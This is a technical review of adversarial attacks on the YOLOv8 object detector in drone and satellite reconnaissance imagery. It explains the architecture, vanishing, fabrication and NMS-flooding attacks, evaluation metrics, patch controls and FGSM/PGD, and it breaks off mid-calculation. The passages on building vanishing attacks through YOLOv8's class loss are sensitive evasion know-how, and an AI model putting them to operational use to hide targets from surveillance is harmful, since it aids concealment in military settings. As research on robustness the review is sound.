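# Adversarial perturbations and patches against YOLOv8 object detection in surveillance and reconnaissance imagery

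## Overhead imagery and how YOLOv8 finds objects in it

YOLOv8 is an object detection model that takes an image and returns a box around each object it finds, with a class label and a confidence score. The software company Ultralytics released it in January 2023 with open code and pretrained weights. Armed forces and government agencies use such detectors to find vehicles, aircraft and ships in overhead images. Someone who wants to stay hidden can use an adversarial attack, which changes the image file (a perturbation) or the scene itself (a printed patch) so that the detector misses real objects or reports objects that are not there. Where a detector is vulnerable to these attacks depends on what the images look like and how it turns pixels into boxes.

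Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military term for collecting and analysing information, here from overhead images. The sensors are carried on platforms ranging from small quadcopters to satellites. In *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, Chen and Chu (2024) divide them into optical cameras, which record visible light; infrared cameras, which record heat; and synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radio echoes. They also point out that an aircraft cannot carry much computing power, so designers tend to favour small models.

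The main reason to automate detection is that human attention is limited. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes searching camera streams by eye as tedious and exhausting. It also says that there are too few operators for the number of streams, and that some threats are so small or well camouflaged that people barely notice them.

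In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar describes how a team called Avengers built a large labelled set of battlefield images for Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and trained models on it. Several small models, each for one kind of footage, such as satellite images or video from a particular drone's camera, were more accurate than a single general model. The models work alongside VEZHA, a system that streams live drone video to analysts. The models move feeds with visible activity to the top of the queue, and after the flight they process the hardest material, such as low-resolution or high-altitude footage. At the time of the report, people still did most of the classifying and logging.

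Much of this software starts from public models. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine retrained such models on its own frontline data, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* lists YOLO, without a version number, among the models that Russian developers adapt for military use. A case study from the software company WEZOM (2025) describes a YOLOv8 system it built for a government defence agency whose analysts needed days to identify strategic objects in aerial reconnaissance images. The system was built to find aircraft, refineries, ports and military vehicles in satellite and drone images. WEZOM started from DOTA, a public collection of labelled aerial pictures, and used boxes that can rotate to fit objects lying at an angle. The case study is decent evidence that YOLOv8 has entered this line of work, but because WEZOM is describing its own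 product for a customer it does not name, it is weak evidence of how well YOLOv8 performs there.

As of 2026, YOLOv8 has at least four successors, YOLOv9 to YOLO12. In *Comparative analysis of neural network models for detecting unmanned aerial vehicles*, Vychegzhanin, Tatarinova and Myshkin (2026) tested YOLO versions on detecting drones, and a fine-tuned YOLO11m performed best. Engineers still deploy YOLOv8, and researchers still study it, because it remains the most mature and widely supported version for the small computers aboard industrial drones, according to *Systematic Evaluation of YOLOv8 Variants for UAV-Based Object Detection* (2026).

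### How many pixels an object gets

The most useful number about an overhead image is its ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground that one pixel covers. An object's length in pixels is its real length divided by the GSD. At 0.3 m per pixel, a resolution typical of good commercial satellite images, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide is 15 pixels long and covers 90 pixels in area. At 0.056 m per pixel, which a drone can reach, the same car is about 80 pixels long and covers about 2,600.

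For a camera pointing straight down, GSD grows in proportion to altitude, so doubling a drone's altitude halves the length in pixels of every object below it. The same kind of object can therefore appear at very different sizes during one flight. *Systematic Evaluation of YOLOv8 Variants for UAV-Based Object Detection* gives a range from 8-pixel pedestrians at an altitude of 100 m to 80-pixel vehicles at 20 m. The view from above also hides most of the features that make objects recognisable at street level, so a vehicle looks like a plain rectangle and a pedestrian almost like a dot. A model trained only on ground-level photographs usually needs further training to detect objects from above.

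### From image to 8,400 candidate boxes

Suppose a drone records a video frame of 1280 × 720 pixels. YOLOv8's usual input is a square of 640 × 640, so the software shrinks the frame to 640 × 360 and fills the rest of the square with grey. This halves each object's length and width, so a car 15 pixels long enters the network 7 or 8 pixels long, as if the GSD had doubled.

Shrinking a whole satellite scene to 640 pixels would make cars too small to detect. A scene 10,000 pixels on a side at 0.3 m per pixel covers 3 km of ground on a side, so a car in the shrunken image would be less than one pixel long. Operators instead cut the scene into tiles and run the detector on each one. If the tiles are 640 × 640 and overlap by 128 pixels, so that a car cut off at the edge of one tile appears whole in another, the scene needs 20 rows of 20 tiles, or 400 runs. A last step merges the duplicate boxes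 from the overlaps.

The image first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that slide small filters across it. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and deeper ones to whole shapes. Five of these layers move their filters two cells at a time, which halves the grid's width and height, from 640 cells on a side to 320, 160, 80, 40 and finally 20. Each cell of the last grid corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 input pixels. A car 15 pixels long fills less than half the width of that block, and *SPD-CBAM* (Huang, 2026) calls the loss of detail in these steps irreversible.

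The feature pyramid, or neck, partly makes up for it by passing information between the 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 grids, first from coarse to fine and then back. The coarse grid holds more information about what an object is, and the fine grid holds more about where it is, so the exchange gives all three grids some of both.

Then comes the head, which makes the predictions. Every cell of every grid proposes one box:

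80 × 80 + 40 × 40 + 20 × 20 = 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 candidate boxes.

YOLOv8 produces the same number of candidates per tile for an empty desert as for a crowded car park. The 400 tiles in the satellite scene above produce 3.36 million candidates, nearly all of them on bare ground.

Two separate branches of the head work on each cell. The box branch estimates four distances, from the cell's centre to the left, top, right and bottom edges of the object. For each distance, it assigns probabilities to the values 0 to 15, measured in cell widths, and takes their weighted average. For example, suppose a cell in the finest grid, where cells are 8 pixels wide, is centred at pixel (404, 244), and the branch returns 1 cell for left and right and half a cell for top and bottom. The box then runs from (396, 240) to (412, 248), making it 16 pixels wide and 8 high. This design is called anchor-free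 because it doesn't use anchors, the few preset box shapes per cell that earlier versions such as YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 adjusted to fit the object.

The class branch returns one number per class for the same cell. VisDrone, a widely used set of drone images, has ten classes, so each of the 8,400 candidates gets ten numbers.

During training, YOLOv8 assigns candidates to each labelled object. It considers the cells whose centres lie inside the object's box and picks up to ten whose current predictions score best on class and box fit combined. Small objects therefore train far fewer cells than large ones. A car of 80 × 32 pixels contains about fifty cell centres across the three grids, while a car of 15 × 6 pixels contains one or two.

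### From candidates to reported objects

The raw class numbers can take any value. A sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps each one to a score between 0 and 1. A raw value z of 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.50 and −1.1 becomes 0.25. YOLOv8 applies the function to each class separately, so the scores need not add up to one, and a candidate can score 0.70 for "car" and 0.55 for "van" at once. On empty ground, every class should score close to zero.

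The highest class score becomes the candidate's confidence. The software discards every candidate below the confidence threshold, which Ultralytics sets to 0.25 by default. A lower threshold recovers some faint objects but also lets in more false detections. Because operators can change the threshold, two units running the same model can detect different objects in the same image.

**YOLOv8 has no separate objectness score**, unlike YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and this changes what an attack must do to hide an object. The older models estimate how likely each candidate box is to hold any object at all, then multiply that objectness score by the class score to get a confidence. An objectness of 0.6 and a "car" score of 0.9 give a confidence of 0.54. If an attack lowers the objectness to 0.1, the confidence drops to 0.09, and no class score can raise it above 0.1. An attack can therefore suppress a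 candidate by lowering a single number. To hide an object from YOLOv8, it has to push every class score of every candidate on that object below the threshold. In the earlier example, if "car" falls from 0.70 to 0.10 but "van" stays at 0.55, YOLOv8 still detects the vehicle and labels it a van.

The Ultralytics code trains YOLOv8 only on class scores, box overlap and the distribution of the edge distances. Papers sometimes describe this incorrectly. *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes an objectness term in its YOLOv8 training formula, but that term belongs to older YOLO versions.

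Several neighbouring cells usually detect the same object, so the remaining boxes include duplicates. To remove them, the detector needs to measure how much two boxes overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes are 20 × 20 pixels and one is 5 pixels to the right of the other, they share 15 × 20 = 300 pixels and together cover 400 + 400 − 300 = 500, so their IoU is 0.6. The same 5-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.88 for boxes of 80 × 80 pixels but only 0.33 for boxes of 10 × 10, which is one reason small objects do badly in any test that uses IoU.

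Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit (0.7 by default in Ultralytics' software), and repeats this with the next-best remaining box until none are left. If one box on a 20-pixel car has a confidence of 0.82 and a second, 2 pixels to the side, has 0.74, their IoU is also 0.82, so NMS deletes the weaker box. NMS does not distinguish duplicates from neighbouring objects, so it may delete a real vehicle's box in traffic jams filmed at an angle, where vehicles can overlap by 60 to 80%. Because it only compares boxes of the same class, a vehicle that one cell labels "car" and another "van" can appear twice in the output.

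### Clean accuracy, and how much the detector misses

Evaluators score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. A prediction usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a hand-drawn box that hasn't already been matched to another prediction. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

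Both depend on the confidence threshold, so the standard summary runs through all thresholds. Imagine an image with four real cars and five predicted ones, listed from most to least confident:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

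Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The first two cars each add 0.25 × 1.00, the third adds 0.25 × 0.75, and the fourth, which the detector never finds, adds nothing, for a total of 0.69. If trucks in the same test reach 0.30, the mean average precision (mAP) over the two classes is about 0.49. mAP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match, while mAP50–95 averages the results over ten IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95 and is lower. Neither number measures how many objects a user would miss at a particular confidence threshold. This detector finds two of the four cars at a threshold of 0.55 and three at 0.25.

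YOLOv8 can miss most of the people in drone images even when nobody is attacking it. Huang trained the small YOLOv8s model at 640 × 640 on the two classes of people in VisDrone, a dataset from 14 Chinese cities whose images contain about 41 objects each, with an average size of only 22 pixels. The model reached an mAP50 of 30.5%, with a precision of 54.2% and a recall of 32.8%. At those rates, it finds 328 of every 1,000 people and produces about 277 false detections. People are among the smallest objects in VisDrone, so the result does not carry over directly to vehicles. Huang also divided the images into training and test sets himself, which limits comparison with other VisDrone results.

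*Systematic Evaluation of YOLOv8 Variants for UAV-Based Object Detection* covers all ten classes and reports far lower scores, with 6.1% mAP50 for YOLOv8s and 12.7% for the larger YOLOv8l, which had a recall of 16.5%. I hesitate to rely on these figures, and I expect other readers would too.

The study quotes 21.4% from earlier literature for RetinaNet, an older detector, but lists it at 9.6% in its own comparison, so something in the training or scoring probably lowers all of its results. Comparisons within the study are more useful. Raising the input from 640 to 1280 pixels improved YOLOv8l from 12.7% to 15.9% but slowed it from about 30 frames per second to 8. Nearly all of the improvement came from small objects. Bicycles rose from 2.2% to 3.9%, while cars barely changed from around 40%.

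Other researchers have modified the network to detect small targets. Lei (2025), in *SPDC-YOLO*, removed the coarsest detection grid, among other changes, and still gained 3.4% in mAP50 on VisDrone over YOLOv8n, the smallest version of YOLOv8. Huang's modified network raised recall to 42.6%, so it still missed more than half of the people.

Much higher scores mostly reflect easier images. Al-Omari and colleagues report an mAP50 of 92.3% and a recall of 88.3% for YOLOv8l on a public dataset of 12 classes, most of them military. One class, "weapon", scores 90.2%. A metre-long rifle would cover only three or four pixels at 0.3 m per pixel, so many of these images were probably taken from much closer than a satellite or a high-flying drone. The same architecture can miss one object in eight or two in three, depending on the images, so the number of objects missed under attack is hard to interpret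 without the number missed in clean versions of the same images.

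## What counts as a successful attack: misses, false detections and wrong labels

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label changes. A detector returns a list of boxes, labels and scores, so it can be wrong in more ways. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) sorts published attacks by the errors they cause. The errors that matter for overhead images are misses, false detections, wrong labels, shifted boxes and slow processing. Many attacks cause more than one of these.

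### What has to change inside YOLOv8

A miss is a real object that the detector fails to report, and an attack that aims to cause misses is called a vanishing attack. Because YOLOv8 has no objectness score to suppress, such an attack has to keep every class score on the object below the confidence threshold of 0.25. The 80 × 32 pixel car described earlier has around fifty cell centres, and VisDrone has ten classes, so about 500 scores must end up below the threshold, though most already start there. Suppressing only the highest-scoring box is not enough, because NMS deletes the weaker boxes only while that box is present. If the top box on a car has a confidence of 0.82 and its neighbour 0.74, lowering the top one to 0.10 means that NMS keeps the neighbour and the car is still detected. The 15 × 6 pixel car has only one or two cell centres, so an attacker has far fewer scores to suppress.

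A false detection is a reported object that is not there, and an attack that aims to produce one is a fabrication attack. Producing any false detection is fairly easy, because the attacker needs to raise just one class score above the threshold, on any of the 8,400 candidates. That score may have to change more than the score of a real object would to hide it, though. A candidate on bare ground with a score of 0.01 has a raw value of −4.6 before the sigmoid, which must rise by 3.5 for the score to reach 0.25, while the raw value for the box at 0.82 has to fall by only 2.6. Producing a believable aircraft on a particular apron is harder, because the attacker needs the right candidate, the right class and a sensible box.

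For a wrong label, another class has to score higher than the correct one, which may take only a small change. If a candidate scores 0.70 for "car" and 0.55 for "van", lowering the raw "car" value by 0.65 makes the scores equal. To replace the label completely, the attack has to change every candidate on the vehicle, because otherwise YOLOv8 may report both a car and a van.

An attack can also shift the box by altering the four edge distances, without changing the class scores. If the box on a 15 × 6 pixel car moves three pixels across the car's width (90 cm at 0.3 m per pixel), its IoU with the true box drops to 0.33. An evaluator who requires 0.5 will record a miss and a false detection.

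*Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), a survey, links wrong labels to the class branch, shifted boxes to the box branch, and false detections to non-maximum suppression (NMS). The link to NMS fits attacks that produce hundreds of false detections, but a single false detection in YOLOv8 needs only a high enough class score.

An attack can slow processing only in the steps after the network, because the network does the same arithmetic for every image of a given size. One of these steps is NMS, which takes longer when more boxes are above the threshold.

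### Flooding NMS

NMS deletes a box only if it overlaps a more confident one. Two neighbouring cells in YOLOv8's finest grid have centres 8 pixels apart. If both predict an 80 × 80 pixel box around the same truck, the IoU is 0.82 and NMS deletes the less confident one. If both boxes shrink to 6 × 6 pixels, they no longer touch, so NMS keeps both.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, turned this into an attack. Their method adjusts the pixels of an image to minimise the following quantity, averaged over the candidate boxes of the classes under attack:

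(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

Minimising the confidence term pushes scores towards 1, so the boxes pass the threshold. Minimising the area term makes the boxes smaller, so fewer of them overlap enough for NMS to remove them. The researchers also tried penalising the overlap between every pair of boxes directly, but this was slower and failed more often.

Daedalus was tested digitally on YOLOv3 with everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. At least 90% of the reported boxes were false even at the weakest setting, and up to 99.9% were false at strong settings. mAP fell from 45–59% to 0–17.8%. Changing the overlap limit in NMS hardly weakened the attack. Each image took about 22 minutes to compute on one graphics card, so this version is too slow for live video.

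*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to slow a detector down while preserving its original detections. The attack adds the same perturbation to every image. The perturbation is computed using three terms, which increase the number of boxes entering non-maximum suppression (NMS), shrink those boxes and preserve the original detections. On YOLOv5s, with digitally altered driving images, the number of boxes entering NMS rose from about 80 to 9,000, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. With a larger perturbation and no preservation term, 19,200 boxes entered NMS, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. This version slowed video processing from about 40 frames per second to 16.

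The version that preserved detections put its false boxes towards the sides of the picture, where driving images seldom contain cars. Overhead images have no such fixed layout, so they would probably be closer to PASCAL VOC, a mixed collection of photographs on which the same settings got only 3,000 boxes into NMS.

YOLOv8 is harder to slow down than YOLOv5 because it proposes fewer boxes. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes EVADE, in which Monteuuis and colleagues evaluated four NMS attacks on 15 YOLO models. At most about 25,000 boxes reach NMS in YOLOv5 and about 8,000 in YOLOv8. Monteuuis and colleagues concluded from timing curves that no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed a 100 ms limit when NMS runs on a GPU. On a CPU, the delay for YOLOv8 stayed under 500 ms. The 8,000 figure matches a 640 × 640 input. At 1280 × 1280, which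 operators may choose to find small objects, YOLOv8 has 33,600 candidates and Ultralytics' software passes up to 30,000 of them to NMS, so the margin is smaller.

By default, the same software reports only the 300 most confident boxes per image. It applies this limit after NMS, so the limit does not reduce NMS's work. If an attack produces 300 false detections more confident than the real vehicles, they could push those vehicles off the list, turning a fabrication attack into a vanishing attack.

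An attack can also cause delays after detection, when tracking software matches each new box to the vehicles it is already following through a video. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked this step in systems with newer detectors that don't use NMS. In one driving frame, YOLO26's detections rose from 7 to 40. With a common tracker, ByteTrack, detection and tracking together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long when the perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, but still met every 33 ms deadline. At 32 levels, ByteTrack missed 62% of its deadlines when paired with YOLOv10-n.

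### What each error costs an analyst

The harm an error does depends on how the detector's output is used. In a system like Ukraine's, which puts drone feeds with visible activity first, a miss is the worst error because the feed stays near the bottom of the queue and nobody has a reason to open it.

A false detection at least prompts someone to check the image, and that person can usually dismiss it quickly. But if each of the 400 tiles of a satellite scene contained one false detection, checking them at five seconds each would take more than half an hour. Wang and colleagues single out military object recognition as a task in which false detections are especially damaging. An analyst would easily notice 300 boxes on one image, but would then have to search it by eye. A single believable false detection could do more harm if it led to a reconnaissance flight to an empty field.

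A wrong label matters little when someone inspects the box, but if software passes on only objects labelled "tank", a tank labelled "truck" is effectively missed. A box that is off by a metre rarely affects a search, but it may matter when another system uses the coordinates without a human check. Delay is mainly a problem for live video. At the roughly 37 ms per frame added in the Phantom Sponges video test, a satellite scene of 400 tiles would take only about 15 seconds longer to process.

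### How the measures disagree

Most papers report either the drop in mAP or an attack success rate (ASR), defined here as the share of objects detected in the clean image on which the attack makes the detector fail. Papers differ on what counts as failure, and some count images where others count objects, so an ASR of 60% in one paper may not be comparable to 60% in another. Winter and colleagues give the example of EBAD, a mislabelling attack that succeeds if the detector gives the chosen object the attacker's label with an IoU above 0.3. For the vanishing attack ASC, a correct detection needs an IoU above 0.5 and a confidence above a threshold that varies by detector.

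Winter and colleagues add two measures that help to separate the errors. APloc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a car labelled "van" still counts as found. CSR, the classification success ratio, is the fraction of real objects for which the most confident box that overlaps the object well enough has the correct label. Missed objects stay in the denominator and lower CSR too, although the paper describes it as independent of localisation failures, so it is best read next to APloc.

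Suppose an image contains ten cars and nothing else of interest, and the detector finds all ten without error. Four invented attacks give these results:

| Attack | mAP | APloc | CSR | ASR, misses only | Wrong boxes among those reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0% |
| Six cars become "van" | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0% | 60% |
| Six cars vanish | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% | 0% |
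| Thirty false cars, more confident than the real ones | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0% | 75% |
| Thirty false cars, less confident than the real ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 75% |

Relabelling six cars and hiding six cars give the same mAP, though an analyst would much prefer the relabelling. The two fabrication attacks produce the same forty boxes, thirty of them false, but rank them differently. When the false cars rank above the real ones, precision never exceeds 10/40, so mAP drops to 0.25. When they rank below, every real car is counted before the first false one, so mAP doesn't change.

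Real attacks show similar gaps. Winter and colleagues ran EBAD digitally against YOLOv3 on the VOC2007 photographs and found that CSR fell by 51.0% but APloc by only 19.5%. The detector still found most of the objects but mislabelled many of them. The 74.5% drop in mAP would, on its own, suggest that the detector had missed most objects.

Phantom Sponges cut YOLOv3's mAP by only 16.0% in the same benchmark. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attack's aim to preserve the original detections. That explanation is doubtful, because the settings they list turn off the term that preserves detections. Shapira and colleagues found that YOLOv5s lost 82% of the original objects with those settings. The perturbation may have worked poorly on this copy of YOLOv3, or the mAP calculation may not have reflected much of the damage, as in the last row of the table.

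For reconnaissance, the most useful figures are the numbers of misses and false detections per image at the confidence threshold operators use, reported for both attacked and clean images.

### A plain sheet on a car roof

If someone lays a plain sheet over the roof of a car and the detector stops reporting the car, this is a successful attack under the definition of ASR, even though nobody optimised the sheet. When a study tests only adversarial patches, readers cannot tell how many of the misses any object of the same size would have caused.

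Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this with a size-matched control. They placed optimised decals, 2 m on a side, on vehicles in computer-rendered aerial scenes, then repeated the test with an unoptimised cargo design of the same size on the same vehicles. Only vehicles that the model had found in the clean scene counted, which for detectors meant a confidence and an IoU of at least 0.5. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the net attack success:

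net = ASR with the optimised decal − ASR with the control

The researchers optimised the decals on RetinaNet and on SegFormer-B0, a model that labels individual pixels instead of drawing boxes. They then tested the decals on other models, including YOLOv8n, so the results below do not show how effective a decal optimised for YOLOv8n could be. The test set had 2,534 views of a box truck and two pickups from altitudes of 19 to 63 m. The work was all digital apart from a small trial with printed decals on model vehicles.

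| Decal tested on YOLOv8n | ASR | Control | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced digital colours | 6.3% | 3.7% | 2.6 points |
| Colours measured from a real printer | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 points (before rounding) |

Of every 1,000 vehicles that YOLOv8n detected in the clean scenes, it lost 63 with the digital-colour decal and 37 with the control, so the optimised pattern accounts for about 26. With the printer-colour decal, nine tenths of the losses would also have occurred with the control. Three optimisation runs for each set of colours gave average ASRs of 6.2% for digital colours and 4.4% for printer colours, so the ranking of the two decals looks stable. It is much less certain that the rates would hold for other vehicles, because the test used only three.

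None of the four detectors in the study showed a net effect above 2.6 percentage points. Shrestha and colleagues write that the control accounts for between half and nine tenths of the raw attack success rate (ASR). For Faster R-CNN, however, the share is closer to a third, since they report an ASR of 1.1% for the control and 3.2% and 2.9% for the decals.

The measured effect of an attack also depends on the control. The cargo design made SegFormer-B0 fail on 0.1% of vehicles, a plain grey square of the same size on 8.2%, and the printer-colour decal on 12.7%. The decal's net effect is therefore 12.6 points against the cargo design but only 4.5 against the grey square. The YOLOv8n results use the cargo design as the control, so a plain sheet might account for more of the misses there than the cargo design does.

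Some of these failures also depend on the confidence threshold. In three examples of successful attacks on RetinaNet, the highest remaining vehicle score was between 0.42 and 0.49, compared with between 0.57 and 0.90 in the clean scenes. These attacks counted as misses because the threshold was 0.50. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector would still have reported a vehicle.

For perturbations, the matching control is random noise with the same budget, which seems to have very little effect. Shapira and colleagues found that random noise did not slow NMS. *TrackFlood* reports a check on only six frames, in which YOLOv10-n averaged 7.5 detections on clean images, 7.3 and 7.7 with two kinds of noise, and 10.5 with the optimised perturbation. The control matters more for patches because they cover part of the object.

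An operator who wants to know how many vehicles will go unreported needs the raw ASR, which includes vehicles missed because a tarpaulin covers them. Someone choosing a defence against adversarial patches also needs the net attack success. In the YOLOv8n test, a defence that cancelled the effect of the digital-colour pattern, but not of the object itself, would recover about 26 of the 63 lost vehicles.

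## How FGSM and PGD perturbations work on a detector

An adversarial perturbation can change almost every pixel of an image file by so little that a person sees the same picture. An attacker finds these changes with the calculation used to train a detector, but applies it to the pixels instead of the network's weights.

### The gradient with respect to pixels

During training, software compares the detector's output with the correct labels and calculates the loss, a single number that measures the error. It then calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient for each pixel's colour values instead. A 640 × 640 image has three colour values per pixel, so this gradient has 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 entries, which can all be calculated with one forward and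 one backward pass through the network.

Suppose the gradient of the loss has an entry of +0.3 for the red value of one pixel. A small increase in that value raises the loss, which means the detector's output gets worse. If the entry for a neighbouring pixel's red value is −0.002, a small decrease in that value also raises the loss, but by much less.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

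x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y the correct labels, θ the weights and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, +1 or −1. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 allows a change of up to two levels.

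With that budget, the red value above rises by 2 and its neighbour falls by 2, although the neighbour's gradient entry is 150 times smaller. FGSM can ignore the size of the entries because each value has its own limit, and changing every value by its full limit gives the largest total effect. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, a change of about one level per value made the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph.

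### From one step to many

FGSM calculates the gradient once, at the clean image, and treats it as constant over the whole step, but the gradient changes along the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

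1. Start from the clean image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget: if a value is now more than ε from its original, set it to the nearest allowed value.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

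Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round of this loop as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where Π is the projection. Take a pixel value of 120, a budget of 6 levels and a step of 1, and leave out the random start. If the gradient is positive for the first seven rounds, the value climbs to 126, and the projection cancels the seventh step. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 125. FGSM would have jumped to 126 and stayed there.

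PGD lowers detection accuracy much more than FGSM on overhead images. Dai et al. (2024), in *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, tested both methods digitally, with changes of up to 6 levels, on detectors trained on NWPU VHR-10, a ten-class set of aerial and satellite images. FGSM lowered YOLOv4's mAP from 89.5% to 68.0%, while ten steps of PGD lowered it to 7.1%. YOLOv5s's mAP fell from 90.4% to 58.3% with FGSM and to 13.5% with PGD.

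The random start matters less. PGD without it is called BIM or I-FGSM. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which includes all three attacks as standard tests, describes the random start as a way to explore more of the budget. But in Dai et al.'s comparison, I-FGSM did slightly better than PGD on all five detectors, though the loss weights were not always the same. A single random start can be unlucky, so random starts are mainly useful when an evaluator runs the attack several times and keeps the best result.

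Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several small images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-only attack would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, but YOLOv4 showed a similar pattern, and its mAP hardly fell further after about ten steps.

### What an attacker can do with YOLOv8's loss

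The formulas above work with any loss, so the choice of loss largely determines which error the attack causes. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) defines two basic versions of the attack. One searches for the image within the perturbation budget that has the highest classification loss, and the other searches for the one with the highest localisation loss.

YOLOv8's loss has one class term and two box terms. The table combines Ultralytics' published code with the default weights listed by deepvisiontools, a toolkit that uses the same loss.

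| Term | Candidates it covers | Default weight | Likely result of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | All 8,400, for every class | 0.5 | Misses, wrong labels or false detections |
| Box overlap | Only those assigned to an object | 7.5 | Shifted or misshapen boxes |
| Box distribution | Only those assigned to an object | 1.5 | Box edges in the wrong place |

The distribution term measures the error in the probabilities from which YOLOv8 calculates each edge distance. If the true distance is 1.3 cells, the term is lowest when the value 1 has a probability of 0.7 and the value 2 has a probability of 0.3. An attack that raises this term shifts probability to other values, which moves the edge. Raising either box term does not directly lower the confidence, so an analyst may still see a box on or near the vehicle.

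An attacker can use the class term to cause three errors, depending on the labels supplied. In *TOG* (2020), Chow and colleagues describe a general recipe. To make objects vanish, the attacker supplies an empty list of labels and changes the pixels to lower the loss. To cause wrong labels, the attacker supplies the real objects with false classes and again lowers the loss. To fabricate objects, the attacker reverses the sign of the loss. On older detectors, the vanishing and fabrication attacks use the gradient of the objectness term, according to the follow-up paper *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020).

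YOLOv8 has no objectness term, so a vanishing attack has to use the class term. When the list of labels is empty, Ultralytics' code assigns no candidates to objects, and both box terms become zero. The remaining loss penalizes every class score above zero, which is close to ideal for a vanishing attack. The slope of this penalty with respect to a raw score equals the score after the sigmoid. A box with a confidence of 0.82 therefore contributes 82 times as much to the gradient as an empty candidate at 0.01, assuming that both respond equally to the pixels.

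Raising the ordinary training loss is a less efficient way to hide objects. If the correct label is 1, the slope of the loss at a score of 0.82 is 0.82 − 1 = −0.18, so the most confident detections contribute little at first. YOLOv8 trains with softened labels, so the exact figures differ. Raising the loss also raises scores on empty ground and can add false detections while it removes real ones.

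Combining the classification and box loss terms doesn't always help, because a change that damages the class scores may do little to the boxes. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022), Im Choi and Tian consider it unlikely that an attack on one will also affect the other. They use the objectness term to connect the two, but YOLOv8 has no such term.

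Gradient attacks can almost completely disable YOLOv8. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) digitally attacked all five sizes of the model on COCO photographs. mAP fell from 25.0% to 0.06% for the smallest model, YOLOv8n, and from 40.0% to 0.05% for the largest, YOLOv8x. Their method changes only pixels inside the predicted boxes and uses the size of each gradient entry as well as its sign. It limits the overall distortion of the image but sets no fixed limit on the change to each pixel, so the results are not directly comparable with those of FGSM or PGD.

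The larger models needed stronger perturbations. On one photograph of a bear, the similarity between the clean and attacked images, where 1 means identical, was 0.9996 for YOLOv8n and 0.9436 for YOLOv8x. The attack's measured success also depended on the confidence threshold. Pham and colleagues measured mAP at a threshold of 0.50. In one of their examples, the detector reported no objects at that threshold after 90 steps, but at the default of 0.25 it still reported some, though inaccurately.

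### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, in which a raw score is a weighted sum of all pixel values. If every value moves by ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of values. For a 640 × 640 image, a budget of 2/255 and an invented average weight of 0.001, the shift is

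0.00784 × 0.001 × 1,228,800 ≈ 9.6

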